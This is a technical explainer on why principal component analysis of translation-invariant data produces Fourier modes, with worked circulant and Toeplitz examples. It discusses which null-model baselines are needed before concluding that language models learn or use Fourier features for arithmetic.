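# Fourier modes as the default principal components of translation-invariant data, and the baselines this calls for

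## Principal components, Fourier modes and the question of where a pattern comes from

Language models are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. They represent each word or word fragment (a *token*) as a long list of numbers, and researchers who compare these lists repeatedly find the same shapes. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the twelve months lie in calendar order around a circle. The lists for number tokens partly repeat every 2, 5 and 10 steps as one counts upwards. Sine and cosine waves underlie both patterns, which are called Fourier structure after the mathematician Joseph Fourier.

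Such patterns look as if they could be part of how a model does arithmetic. Adding five hours on a clock face means turning the hand through five twelfths of a circle, and a model could use a circle of months to add months in the same way. Engels and colleagues called their circles the fundamental unit of computation in calendar sums, and supported this with experiments that altered the circle inside the network. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) drew a similar conclusion from the waves in number tokens. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) modelled numbers as a helix, a straight line combined with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. According to *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the field has broadly taken these findings as evidence that models learn structured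 representations of number from predicting text.

A duller explanation comes from linear algebra. If the similarity of two things depends only on the distance between them, principal component analysis, the standard method for plotting high-dimensional data, will produce sine and cosine waves, whatever system made the data. So a circle found inside a network may come from structure already in its inputs.

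### Vectors, covariance and principal components

An *item* is one of the things being compared, such as a month, a number token, a place or a moment in time. Its *representation vector* is the list of numbers a system holds for it, and each position in the list is a *feature*. Suppose a system with two features represents winter as (7, 7), spring as (6, 4), summer as (3, 3) and autumn as (4, 6). The average of the four vectors is (5, 5). Subtracting it from each vector, called *centring*, leaves (2, 2), (1, −1), (−2, −2) and (−1, 1).

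*Covariance* measures whether two features rise and fall together. To compute it, we multiply their centred values for each item, add the products, and divide by one less than the number of items. For the seasons this gives (4 − 1 + 4 − 1)/3 = 2. The covariance of a feature with itself is its variance, which here is 10/3 for both features. The covariance matrix is a square table of these numbers, with rows (10/3, 2) and (2, 10/3).

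An *eigenvector* of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its *eigenvalue* is the factor by which the matrix stretches it. Multiplying the seasons' covariance matrix by (1, 1) gives (16/3, 16/3), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 16/3. Another eigenvector is (1, −1), with eigenvalue 4/3.

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) uses these eigenvectors as new axes. The top eigenvector is the direction along which the data vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance uncorrelated with those before it (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016, *Principal component analysis*). Each eigenvalue equals the variance along its axis. In the example, the diagonal (1, 1) accounts for 80% of the total variance. An item's position along an axis is its *score*. Winter scores 2.83 on the leading axis, summer −2.83, and spring and autumn zero. On the other axis,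 spring scores 1.41, autumn −1.41, and winter and summer zero. Plotted on both axes, the seasons lie in calendar order around a flattened circle.

When data have thousands of features, people often look only at a plot of the scores on two leading components. Jolliffe and Cadima stress that PCA serves mainly to describe data, not to draw inferences from them. Flipping the sign of an eigenvector gives an equally valid one, so whether a circle of months runs clockwise or anticlockwise is arbitrary.

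### The same picture from the items' side

PCA as described so far compares features. One can instead compare items. The *inner product* of two vectors, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up, is large when they point the same way and negative when they point apart. The *Gram matrix* lists the inner products of all pairs of items. For the centred seasons it looks like this:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
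|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 8 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Spring | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Summer | −8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

An eigenvector of this table has one entry per season, so it is a pattern over the items. The two that matter are (1, 0, −1, 0), with eigenvalue 16, and (0, 1, 0, −1), with eigenvalue 4. They are the two lists of PCA scores, apart from scale.

This holds in general. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the centred vectors, and let Xᵀ be X with its rows and columns exchanged. The covariance matrix is XᵀX divided by n − 1, where n is the number of items, and the Gram matrix is XXᵀ. If a direction a satisfies XᵀXa = λa, multiplying both sides by X gives XXᵀ(Xa) = λ(Xa). Xa is the list of scores on that direction, so the scores on each principal component form an eigenvector of the Gram matrix. The two matrices also share their non-zero eigenvalues, up to the factor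 n − 1. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Scaling, Sammon Mapping, and Isomap*, present the same fact as an equivalence between PCA and classical multidimensional scaling, a method that draws a map of items from a table of their similarities.

The similarities between items therefore determine the PCA plot, up to flips and rotations that carry no meaning. Two very different systems, such as a neural network and a spreadsheet of word counts, will give the same plot if their centred Gram matrices are equal. These matrices are also small. Twelve months give a 12 × 12 matrix however many features the model has, and centring leaves at most eleven components.

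### Waves over the items

PCA derives its patterns from the data, whereas the *discrete Fourier transform* uses patterns fixed in advance. For N items numbered n = 0 to N − 1, the *Fourier modes* of frequency k are the waves cos(2πkn/N) and sin(2πkn/N), which complete k cycles over the N items. The *period* is the number of items per cycle, N/k. Over the twelve months, the waves with k = 1 have a period of a year and those with k = 2 a period of six months, while at k = 6 the cosine alternates between 1 and −1 from one month to the next.

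To measure how much of each wave a set of representation vectors e(n) contains, Fu and colleagues compute

F(k) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πikn/N), with the sum running over n = 0, …, N − 1.

The complex exponential represents a cosine and a sine together. F(k) has one complex entry per feature, and the *power* at frequency k is the sum of the entries' squared magnitudes. A *Fourier spike* is a frequency whose power is well above that of its neighbours. For the thousand number tokens from 0 to 999, a spike at period 10 is at k = 100.

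Power leaves out only the *phase*, the point in its cycle at which a wave begins. Fernandez-Granda (2020) shows in *Stationarity* that moving a wave along a ring of items changes only its phase. For example, starting the calendar in April instead of January shifts the yearly wave by a quarter of a cycle but leaves its power unchanged.

The raw season vectors have a power of 200 at k = 0, the frequency of a constant, which comes from their shared average of (5, 5). Centring removes it. The remaining power is 20, all of it in the wave of one cycle per year. (The formula splits this equally between k = 1 and k = 3, because k and N − k always have equal power for real numbers.) So four made-up pairs of numbers have a perfect Fourier spike, although no algorithm produced them. This is partly because four centred items can contain only two frequencies, the yearly wave and one that flips sign each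 season. Seven weekdays have only three. A thousand number tokens have five hundred, so a spike among them is less likely to arise by chance.

### When only the distance matters

A statistic of two items has *translation invariance* if it depends only on the separation between them. The *kernel* is the function that maps separation to similarity. For signals in time, this property is usually called stationarity, and Fernandez-Granda's definition also requires a constant mean.

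The seasons above narrowly miss the condition because winter's inner product with itself is 8 and spring's is 2, though the separation is zero in both cases. If we lengthen spring to (2, −2) and autumn to (−2, 2), every row of the Gram matrix holds the values 8, 0, −8, 0, shifted one place from the row above. The kernel is 8 at separation zero, 0 at one step and −8 at two. Both eigenvalues become 16, and the flattened circle in the PCA plot becomes a true circle, with all four seasons at the same distance from the centre.

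The similarity between the first and last items in a sequence depends on whether the sequence wraps around. Seasons, months and weekdays form a ring, with December one step from January, while historical years form a line with two ends. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) uses the physics terms for these, periodic and open boundary conditions, and treats places on a map as the two-dimensional case. If similarity halves with every step, the first and last of four items have similarity 1/8 on a line, where they are three steps apart, but 1/2 on a ring, where they are neighbours. The Fourier transform in the formula above always assumes a ring, so applying it to number tokens makes 999 a neighbour of 0.

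On a ring, translation invariance of the Gram matrix is enough to make Fourier modes its eigenvectors, and therefore the principal components of the data. On a line, the components are still wave-like for many common kernels, with some distortion near the ends. Neither result depends on a network, a training process or a task. Sines and cosines are therefore expected in these cases, even though PCA could return any pattern, which makes a circle of months less surprising than it looks.

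### Three claims about one circle

A researcher who has found a circle or a spike may go on to assert any of three things.

The claim of *structure* is that the representation contains Fourier modes to a degree that needs explaining. It concerns the vectors alone.

The claim of *origin* is that training produced the Fourier modes. They could instead have been in the input already, or the architecture could produce them whatever its weights.

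The claim of *use* is that later layers read the position on the circle and that the network's answer depends on it.

None of these guarantees the next. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) open *Arithmetic in the Wild* by asking whether structure in representations implies structure in computation. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) likewise want to distinguish observed geometry from the meaning and computation that people infer from it. A later claim can also hold without an earlier one. The original transformer, from which most current language models descend, marked each word's position with sine and cosine waves that its designers specified by hand. A network that relies on those waves is using Fourier structure that training did not create.

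### What a baseline can settle

Each claim requires comparing the finding with a *null model*, a precise account of what the data would look like without the claimed mechanism. *A guide to null models for animal social network analysis* (Farine, 2017) recommends randomising the aspect of interest and holding everything else as constant as possible. For example, two birds that often turn up together may be companions, or may both like the same feeder. A null model for companionship keeps each bird's visits to each feeder but shuffles which birds were there at the same time. If the shuffled records contain as many joint sightings as the real ones, feeder preferences are enough to explain the pattern.

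The test compares a statistic, say the power at period 12, on the real data with the same statistic on B datasets generated from the null model. If m of the generated datasets give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + m)/(B + 1). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that recommends this test for explanations of neural networks, notes that it is valid for any B. With twenty generated datasets, though, the p-value can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048.

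The difficulty is in choosing what to randomise, because each choice tests a different claim.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it removes | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation null | The vectors | The link between vectors and the items' names or order | Structure |
| Shuffled labels | The vectors and the fitting method | The link between vectors and the property a fitted classifier must predict | Structure |
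| Matched-kernel null | The measured similarity at each separation | All other regularities | Structure beyond what the kernel supplies |
| Input statistics | The regularities of the data | The network | Origin: whether the data suffice |
| Untrained network | The architecture and the inputs | Whatever training changed | Origin: whether training was needed |

Shuffling the months destroys the calendar order, so any representation in which neighbouring months resemble each other will stand out against a permutation null, and a strong result is evidence of little more than that resemblance. The two baselines for origin support different conclusions. If an untrained network already has the circle, training was not needed to make it. If the raw word counts have it, training may still have put it into the network, but possibly by copying a regularity of the text rather than by discovering a way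 to add months.

The five baselines in the table can't show that the network uses the Fourier component, because they examine only representations and not what later layers do with them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists a similar error among its standard failures, in which researchers measure whether a concept can be read off the network's activations, then report that the network computes it. To test use, researchers have to change the Fourier component while the network is running, see whether the output changes as the supposed algorithm predicts, and compare the effect with that of an equally large change in an unrelated direction.

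## Why similarity on a ring forces Fourier eigenvectors

When items form a ring and their similarity depends only on their separation, the Gram matrix is a *circulant matrix*. Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front, so one row determines the whole matrix. As an invented example, each day of the week could have similarity 1 with itself, 0.5 with the days next to it, 0.2 with the days two steps away and 0.1 with the days three steps away, the maximum separation.

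| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Tue | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Wed | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Thu | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Fri | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Sat | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sun | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

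The Fourier modes are eigenvectors of this table, and they would still be eigenvectors if the four numbers were different.

### The proof

The argument below follows Bamieh's *Discovering Transforms* (2018). It relies on the *shift* S, which moves a list of N numbers one place around the ring: (Sx)(n) = x(n + 1), where position N counts as position 0. For a list with one number per day of the week, S puts Tuesday's number in Monday's place, Wednesday's in Tuesday's, and so on, with Monday's number moving to Sunday's place.

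Let G be a circulant matrix with kernel c, so that multiplying a list x by G gives

(Gx)(n) = Σ c(n − m) x(m), with the sum running over all items m.

If we shift x before multiplying by G, the result at position n is Σ c(n − m) x(m + 1). Writing m in place of m + 1 turns this into Σ c(n + 1 − m) x(m), which is (Gx)(n + 1). So we can shift and multiply in either order, or GS = SG. Changing the index this way requires the ring, because on a line the sum would lose a term at one end and gain one at the other.

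Conversely, if a matrix commutes with S, each entry equals the entry one step down and one step to the right, so the matrix is circulant. Commuting with the shift is therefore equivalent to translation invariance.

If Sv = μv, then v(n + 1) = μv(n), so an eigenvector of S that starts with 1 has entries 1, μ, μ², μ³ and so on. The entries must return to 1 after N steps around the ring, so μᴺ = 1. This equation has exactly N solutions, the complex numbers exp(2πik/N) for k = 0 to N − 1, which lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The eigenvector for each k has entries exp(2πikn/N), which make up the Fourier mode of frequency k, with its cosine and sine combined in one expression.

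Now take any one of these eigenvectors, v, and multiply it by G. Because G and S commute,

S(Gv) = G(Sv) = μ(Gv).

So Gv is also an eigenvector of S, with the same eigenvalue μ. The N eigenvalues of S are all different, so each has eigenvectors along only one direction. Gv must therefore be a multiple of v, which makes v an eigenvector of G as well.

The proof would fail if two eigenvalues of S were equal. Bamieh points out that a shift of several steps works as well as a single step, provided the number of steps and N have no common factor. For days of the week, a two-day shift works because repeating it reaches all seven. Repeating a two-month shift reaches only six of the twelve months. If a table of months stays the same under two-month shifts but not under one-month shifts, its eigenvectors can mix frequencies k and k + 6.

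### The eigenvalues come from the kernel

To find the eigenvalue of a mode, it is enough to multiply the mode by the first row of the table, because the mode's first entry is 1. The result is

λ(k) = Σ c(d) exp(−2πikd/N), with the sum running over d = 0, …, N − 1.

This is the discrete Fourier transform of the kernel. An inner product does not depend on the order of the two vectors, so c(d) = c(N − d). The sine terms in the sum then cancel, leaving

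λ(k) = Σ c(d) cos(2πkd/N).

Replacing k by N − k does not change this value, so the two complex modes with these frequencies share an eigenvalue. Adding and subtracting them gives a cosine and a sine of frequency k, which form a *degenerate pair*. Any rotation of the two gives equally valid eigenvectors, because mixing a cosine and a sine of the same frequency in this way only shifts where the wave starts.

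*Circulant Matrices and Time-Series Analysis* (Pollock, 2001) lists all the real eigenvectors. If N is odd, they are the constant and (N − 1)/2 cosine–sine pairs. If N is even, they are the constant, N/2 − 1 pairs and a mode that alternates between 1 and −1. The alternating mode has no partner because the sine of that frequency is zero at every item. For twelve months, the eigenvectors are a constant, five pairs and one alternating mode.

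λ(k) is also equal to the power at frequency k, as defined in the previous section. In a circulant table, PCA and the Fourier transform thus produce the same numbers by different routes. A researcher who finds a circle in a PCA plot and then a spike at the same frequency has made one observation twice.

Pollock's paper gives an extreme example of how little the sine waves depend on the data. Any list of numbers, even one generated by rolling dice, can be turned into a dataset whose rows are all the list's rotations. The principal components of this dataset are sines and cosines, with variances proportional to the list's power spectrum.

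The theorem also applies to a covariance matrix, whose rows and columns are features. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) uses it this way for images and textures, and defines inputs as translation-invariant if their covariance matrix is circulant. The more common definition requires shifts to leave the whole probability distribution unchanged. The circulant condition is enough for PCA, which uses only covariances, and these depend on how strong each wave is, not on how the phases of different waves line up.

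### A heptagon from four numbers

For the weekdays, the eigenvalue at one cycle per week is

λ(1) = 1 + 2 × (0.5 × 0.623 − 0.2 × 0.223 − 0.1 × 0.901) = 1.354,

where 0.623, −0.223 and −0.901 are the cosines of one, two and three sevenths of a full turn. The same formula gives 0.542 for two cycles per week and 0.304 for three, and each of these values occurs twice. The constant mode has eigenvalue 2.6, the sum of a row.

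Centring removes the constant mode. It doesn't change the other modes because each already sums to zero over the week, as Karkada and colleagues note in their proof for words on a ring. The remaining eigenvalues add up to 4.4. The two components with one cycle per week account for 2 × 1.354/4.4 = 61.6% of the variance, the next pair for 24.6% and the last pair for 13.8%.

A day's scores on a pair are √(2λ/N) times the cosine and sine of the day's angle. On the leading pair, each day is therefore 0.622 from the centre and 51.4 degrees from the next day, which makes the PCA plot a regular heptagon with the days in calendar order.

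A third component, with two cycles per week, bends the heptagon up and down twice on the way round, into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues find such a saddle in the representations of the twelve months and trace it to the same cause, so the extra bend is no more evidence of a mechanism than the circle is.

Rotating the heptagon by three sevenths of a circle moves every day to the position of the day three days later. This follows from the proof, because a shift multiplies each complex mode by a number on the unit circle, which is a rotation. Circles look like a tool for arithmetic because they have this property. The heptagon has the geometry needed to add days to a weekday, though nothing has been computed and the only input was a table with four different numbers.

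### What the symmetry fixes and what it leaves open

| Property of the PCA result | What determines it |
|---|---|
| The Fourier modes are eigenvectors | Symmetry alone |
| The sine and cosine of a frequency have equal variance | Symmetry alone |
| Which frequency comes first | The shape of the kernel |
| Whether few or many frequencies carry power | The shape of the kernel |
| Orientation within a pair | Nothing, if the symmetry is exact |

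The orientation matters when someone interprets a single component. The first principal component of the weekdays might run from Monday to the middle of the Thursday–Friday gap, or start from any other point on the ring. Software returns a pair of perpendicular axes, but the data don't determine which pair.

The same freedom causes trouble in *seriation*, the problem of ordering items when only their similarities are known. Archaeologists use it to date graves by the artefacts they have in common. A standard method sorts the items by their values on one eigenvector of the graph Laplacian, which is the diagonal matrix of the similarity table's row sums minus the table itself. This eigenvector belongs to the smallest eigenvalue above zero, called the Fiedler value. *The seriation problem in the presence of a double Fiedler value* (2022) includes the case of a ring in which each item resembles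 only its two neighbours. The Fiedler value then has both a cosine and a sine eigenvector, so the sorted order depends on which mixture of the two the software returns. Even a well-chosen mixture interleaves items from the two sides of the ring, so recovering the order takes both eigenvectors.

### Why the slowest wave usually comes first

In most plots of months or weekdays, the leading pair completes one cycle because similarity usually falls with distance. Recanati, Kerdreux and d'Aspremont (2018), in *Reconstructing Latent Orderings by Spectral Clustering*, study circulant tables in which similarity never rises as two items move apart round the ring. They prove that the first two non-constant eigenvectors of the Laplacian place the items on a circle in the correct order. Every row of a circulant table has the same sum, so the Laplacian has the same eigenvectors as the table, with the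 ranking reversed.

Any such kernel is a sum of blocks, plus a constant over the whole ring that affects only the constant mode. Each block has one height up to some separation r and is zero beyond it. Its contribution to λ(k) is proportional to the sum of exp(2πikd/N) from d = −r to r. At k = 1 the terms of this sum are neighbouring points on the unit circle and lie mostly in the same direction. At higher frequencies they spread further round the circle and cancel more. So no higher frequency can have a larger eigenvalue than k = 1, though one may equal it.

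Decay alone does not guarantee the order of the frequencies after that. If the weekday similarities were 2.5, 1, 1 and 0 at separations 0 to 3, the eigenvalues for one, two and three cycles would be 3.30, 0.25 and 1.95, so the fastest wave would rank second of the three. This happens because the kernel drops sharply between separations 2 and 3, and high frequencies are required to represent a sharp drop.

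Smoother kernels usually put all the frequencies in order. In an exponential kernel, similarity falls by a constant factor q with each step. On a ring one also adds the contributions of longer routes that go all the way round. Karkada and colleagues derive its eigenvalues, which are proportional to

(1 − q²)/(1 − 2q cos(2πk/N) + q²).

The denominator grows as k goes from 0 to N/2, so each frequency has less power than the one before. When q is larger, similarity reaches further round the ring, the power falls faster, and the variance is concentrated in fewer components. For twelve months, the yearly pair holds 22% of the centred variance if q is 0.1, 43% if q is 0.5 and 62% if q is 0.9.

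Raising only the similarity at separation zero, for instance by adding independent noise of equal size to every item, adds the same amount to every eigenvalue. The order of the frequencies stays the same, but the leading pair's share of the variance falls.

Power at higher frequencies therefore has an ordinary explanation, which can be easy to miss. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) examines how the image-recognition network InceptionV1 represents curves. As a curve turns through 360 degrees, its representation traces a loop with 18.3% of its variance at frequency 2 and 12.0% at frequency 3. The paper warns that Fourier modes can reconstruct any response on a circle, so power at these frequencies is not by itself evidence of periodic structure. It compares the loop with two null models, a pure wave of frequency 1 and the same wave with added noise. The measured power at frequencies 2 and 3 is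 about a hundred times what the noise produces, and the paper concludes that this power is real structure from the network.

That comparison rules out noise, but it doesn't show that the network has separate components for two and three cycles, because any kernel other than a pure cosine spreads power over several frequencies. The invented weekdays have even larger shares at frequencies 2 and 3 (24.6% and 13.8%), although their kernel only decays with distance.

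### When a high frequency leads

Similarity does not have to fall with distance. Suppose days of the week that are two steps apart have similarity 0.5, those three steps apart have 0.2, and neighbours have only 0.1. This could happen if people tend to schedule the same activities on alternate days.

The eigenvalues are again 1.354, 0.542 and 0.304, but 1.354 now belongs to three cycles per week. The PCA plot is the same regular heptagon as before and explains the same 61.6% of the variance, with only the day labels rearranged. The order around the heptagon is now Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday, so a line drawn through the days in calendar order makes a seven-pointed star.

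A list of eigenvalues can't distinguish the two cases, and neither can an unlabeled plot, but the order of the labels shows the frequency. When the frequency shares a factor with N, some items coincide. With twelve months at two cycles per year, January lands on July and February on August, so the plot has only six points.

An even number of items can also produce a leading component without a partner. If each month has similarity 1 with itself, 0.5 with every month an even number of steps away and 0 with the rest, the alternating mode has eigenvalue 3.5 and every other non-constant mode has 0.5. The first component then splits the months into two clumps, odd-numbered and even-numbered, and no circle appears. This table still meets the theorem's conditions, so a missing circle is not evidence that translation invariance has failed.

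### When every frequency ties

Suppose instead that all pairs of different weekdays have the same similarity, 0.2. The table is still circulant, and the Fourier modes are still eigenvectors. But all six non-constant modes now have the same eigenvalue, 0.8, because the kernel has the same value at every non-zero separation.

In this case any pattern that sums to zero over the week is also an eigenvector. One example is 1 for Monday, −1 for Tuesday and 0 for the other days, which is not a sine wave. The seven days are all equally far from one another, so any two perpendicular components hold a third of the variance, and no two-dimensional view of the days is better than any other. When several eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, any basis of their common space also consists of eigenvectors. *Unperturbed* (2017), a mathematical study of how eigenvectors respond to small changes in a matrix, relies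 on this freedom to choose the basis closest to the eigenvectors of the slightly altered matrix.

The theorem guarantees that the Fourier modes are eigenvectors, but not that PCA will return them. In the tied case, PCA's output depends on rounding errors and noise in the data, while the Fourier transform shows equal power at every non-zero frequency and therefore no spike.

A tiny difference in similarity is enough to break the tie. If neighbouring days have similarity 0.201 instead of 0.2, the two components with one cycle per week come first, and a noiseless PCA plot becomes a perfect heptagon. These components hold 33.4% of the variance, barely more than the third that any two would have held before. A neat circle can therefore result from an almost negligible regularity, and the reader needs the share of variance as well as the plot to see this.

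### When the symmetry is slightly broken

Measured tables are never exactly circulant. If Saturday and Sunday had similarity 0.6 in the original weekday table, while other neighbours kept 0.5, the leading pair of eigenvalues would change from 1.354 twice to about 1.40 and 1.34, and the heptagon would become very slightly elongated. The circle of seasons in the previous section looked flattened because its eigenvalues, 16 and 4, were much further apart.

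The orientation changes much more than the eigenvalues. The first component now peaks at the weekend and is lowest on Wednesday. An increase from 0.5 to only 0.501 would have given it almost exactly the same orientation, because it had no fixed orientation before. A researcher might reasonably call this component a weekend axis, but the weekend explains only its orientation. Most of its variance comes from the decay of similarity with distance.

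The plane spanned by the leading pair of eigenvectors is much more stable than the axes within it. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far a group of eigenvectors can turn when the matrix changes. The limit is proportional to the size of the change and inversely proportional to the gap between the group's eigenvalues and the rest (*Spectral Methods for Data Science*, 2020). Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that needs only the gaps of the ideal matrix, which a researcher can compute from the kernel alone.

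In the weekday table, the change has size 0.1 and the gap between the first and second pairs is 0.812. The ratio is about 0.12, so the leading plane can tilt only a little, and the two-cycle wave enters the first component with about 4% of the main wave's amplitude. The gap between the second and third pairs is only 0.238, which raises the ratio to 0.42. Higher frequencies therefore mix first as a table departs from symmetry, and a researcher may find a clean yearly circle followed by components that resemble no single wave.

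May is the month that departs most clearly from the circle. Karkada and colleagues found that its other meaning, as a common English verb, pulls it away from the circle in word embeddings, where each word has one fixed vector. They left May out when computing the principal components so that it would not distort the axes for the other eleven months. May was also out of place in the language model Gemma 2 2B when they supplied only the month's name, but the distortion faded when they used the sentence "The month of the year is May".

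## Items on a line, edge effects and uneven spacing

When items lie on a line, as historical years and number tokens do, and their similarity depends only on the distance between them, their Gram matrix is a *Toeplitz matrix*. Each diagonal is constant, as in a circulant matrix, but the rows do not wrap around. The Fourier modes are no longer exact eigenvectors, because items near an end have neighbours on only one side.

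Three items are enough to see this. Suppose similarity halves with every step:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

On a ring, the constant pattern (1, 1, 1) is always an eigenvector. Here, multiplying it by the table gives (1.75, 2, 1.75), which is not a multiple of (1, 1, 1). The middle entry is larger because B has two close neighbours, while A and C have one each.

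Other waves are not eigenvectors, for the same reason. Multiplying the wave exp(iωm) by a Toeplitz matrix with kernel c gives, at item n, exp(iωn) times the sum of c(d) exp(−iωd), where d = n − m runs over the separations between item n and every item m. On a ring, every item has the same set of separations, so the sum is the same everywhere and is the eigenvalue. On a line, the set changes from item to item, and so does the sum. This hardly matters in the middle of a long line if similarity fades with distance, because the missing terms are tiny. At either end, about half of the sum is missing.

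### Three items and the discrete cosine transform

The table above stays the same if the items are reversed to C, B, A, so each eigenvector must either read the same in both directions or change sign when reversed. The only pattern that changes sign is (1, 0, −1), with eigenvalue 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The others have the form (1, b, 1), and the eigenvector equation reduces to b² + 0.5b − 2 = 0, so b is 1.19 or −1.69.

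These vectors are close to those of the *discrete cosine transform*, which is related to the Fourier transform but designed for lines. Its waves are cos(πk(n + ½)/N) for k = 0 to N − 1, and wave k completes k half-cycles over the N items.

| Eigenvalue | Eigenvector | Phase per step | Discrete cosine vector | Phase per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.843 | (1, 1.19, 1) | 32.5° | (1, 1, 1) | 0° |
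| 0.75 | (1, 0, −1) | 75.5° | (1, 0, −1) | 60° |
| 0.407 | (1, −1.69, 1) | 126.4° | (1, −2, 1) | 120° |

The top eigenvector, (1, 1.19, 1), is a cosine with its peak at B, since it is proportional to (0.84, 1, 0.84) and cos 32.5° is 0.84. It is less than five degrees from (1, 1, 1). If similarity fell by only a tenth per step, the two values of b would be 1.03 and −1.93, and the eigenvectors would be even closer to the cosine vectors. If similarity fell by nine tenths per step, the values would be 1.37 and −1.47.

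Novembre and Stephens mention in *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation* that JPEG image compression uses a two-dimensional discrete cosine transform, partly because its waves are close to the principal components of images and are the same for every image.

PCA also centres the data, which has a larger effect on a line than on a ring. On a line, the constant pattern is not an eigenvector, so removing it alters the other patterns. With three items, the patterns after centring are exactly (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1), with eigenvalues 0.75 and 0.417. Any Toeplitz table of three items gives these two patterns, so finding them is not evidence for a particular kernel.

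Centring also hides the symmetry. The diagonal of the centred table is 0.44, 0.28, 0.44, because the end items lie further from the average than the middle one. A researcher who looks for constant diagonals in a centred Gram matrix may wrongly conclude that translation invariance has failed. The squared distances between items are a safer check, since centring leaves them unchanged.

### How a long line approaches a ring

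Gray's *Toeplitz and Circulant Matrices* compares Toeplitz and circulant tables by filling in corners. If similarity is zero beyond m steps, writing the missing wrap-around similarities into the top-right and bottom-left corners of a Toeplitz table makes it circulant. This changes m(m + 1) entries, however long the line is. For m = 3, it changes 12 of the 100 entries for ten items, and 12 of the million entries for a thousand items.

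Gray extends the argument to kernels that never reach zero, provided that the absolute values of c(d), added over all separations, have a finite sum. He then shows that the two tables have nearly the same eigenvalues on average. On a ring, the eigenvalues are samples of the function

f(ω) = c(0) + 2 Σ c(d) cos(ωd), with the sum running over d = 1, 2, 3, …,

where ω is the phase a wave gains per step. *Szegő's theorem* carries this over to the line. If λ₁ to λ_N are the eigenvalues of the Toeplitz table, then for any continuous function F

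(1/N) Σ F(λ_j) → (1/2π) ∫ F(f(ω)) dω as N grows, with the integral running from 0 to 2π.

Barbarino, Ekström and colleagues (2022) describe this informally in *Theoretical results for eigenvalues, singular values, and eigenvectors of (flipped) Toeplitz matrices*, saying that the eigenvalues, in a suitable order, behave like evenly spaced samples of f. For the halving kernel, f(ω) is 0.75/(1.25 − cos ω), which falls from 3 at ω = 0 to 1/3 at ω = π. It exceeds 1 for a third of all frequencies, so about a third of the eigenvalues on a long line will exceed 1. Even with only three items, one of the three eigenvalues exceeds 1.

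The condition on the kernel excludes similarities that repeat indefinitely. Suppose a thousand items have a fading kernel plus a small ripple, 0.1 × cos(2πd/10), that never dies out. The ripple adds about 50 to the variance along each of two waves of period 10, and twice as much if the line is twice as long. This produces a sharp spike in the spectrum at that period, whereas a fading kernel alone produces a smooth spectrum. Gray's version of the theorem does not cover the ripple, because the ripple's absolute values have no finite sum.

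### Single eigenvalues and eigenvectors

Szegő's theorem concerns averages over all N eigenvalues, but a PCA plot uses only two or three. Gray proves that the largest eigenvalue approaches the maximum of f. For eigenvalues further down, *Eigenvalue superposition expansion for Toeplitz matrix-sequences* (Bogoya and Serra-Capizzano, 2021) gives the approximation λ_j ≈ f(πj/(N + 1)), with an error that shrinks like 1/(N + 1).

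The frequencies in this formula are roughly half a cycle apart, about half the spacing on a ring. Each has a single component instead of the ring's degenerate pair. The ends of the line also determine where each wave starts, so the components can't be rotated freely as they can within a pair on a ring.

The approximation requires f to have a simple shape. In *On the asymptotics of all eigenvalues of Hermitian Toeplitz band matrices*, Böttcher, Grudsky and Maksimenko assume that f rises steadily from its minimum to its maximum and then falls steadily back, with nonzero curvature at both. The halving kernel satisfies this. Without this condition the regular pattern can break down, as *Eigenvalues of even very nice Toeplitz matrices can be unexpectedly erratic* (2017) reports. When f rises and falls several times, different frequencies have the same value of f, and the ends of the line can mix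 them in one eigenvector.

Results about eigenvectors are weaker. Gray leaves them out because, he writes, no theorem shows that the eigenvectors of circulant matrices also work for Toeplitz matrices. Bolla, Szabados and colleagues (2021), in *Block circulant matrices and the spectra of multivariate stationary sequences*, prove something close to this: when a Toeplitz matrix is written in the Fourier basis, every off-diagonal entry tends to zero as the line gets longer, at a rate that depends on how fast the kernel decays.

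This is still not enough to make each Fourier mode an approximate eigenvector. On a longer line the disturbance from the ends is smaller, but neighbouring frequencies are also closer together, so the eigenvalue gaps on which the Davis–Kahan bound depends shrink at least as fast. The ends can therefore keep mixing neighbouring modes however long the line is.

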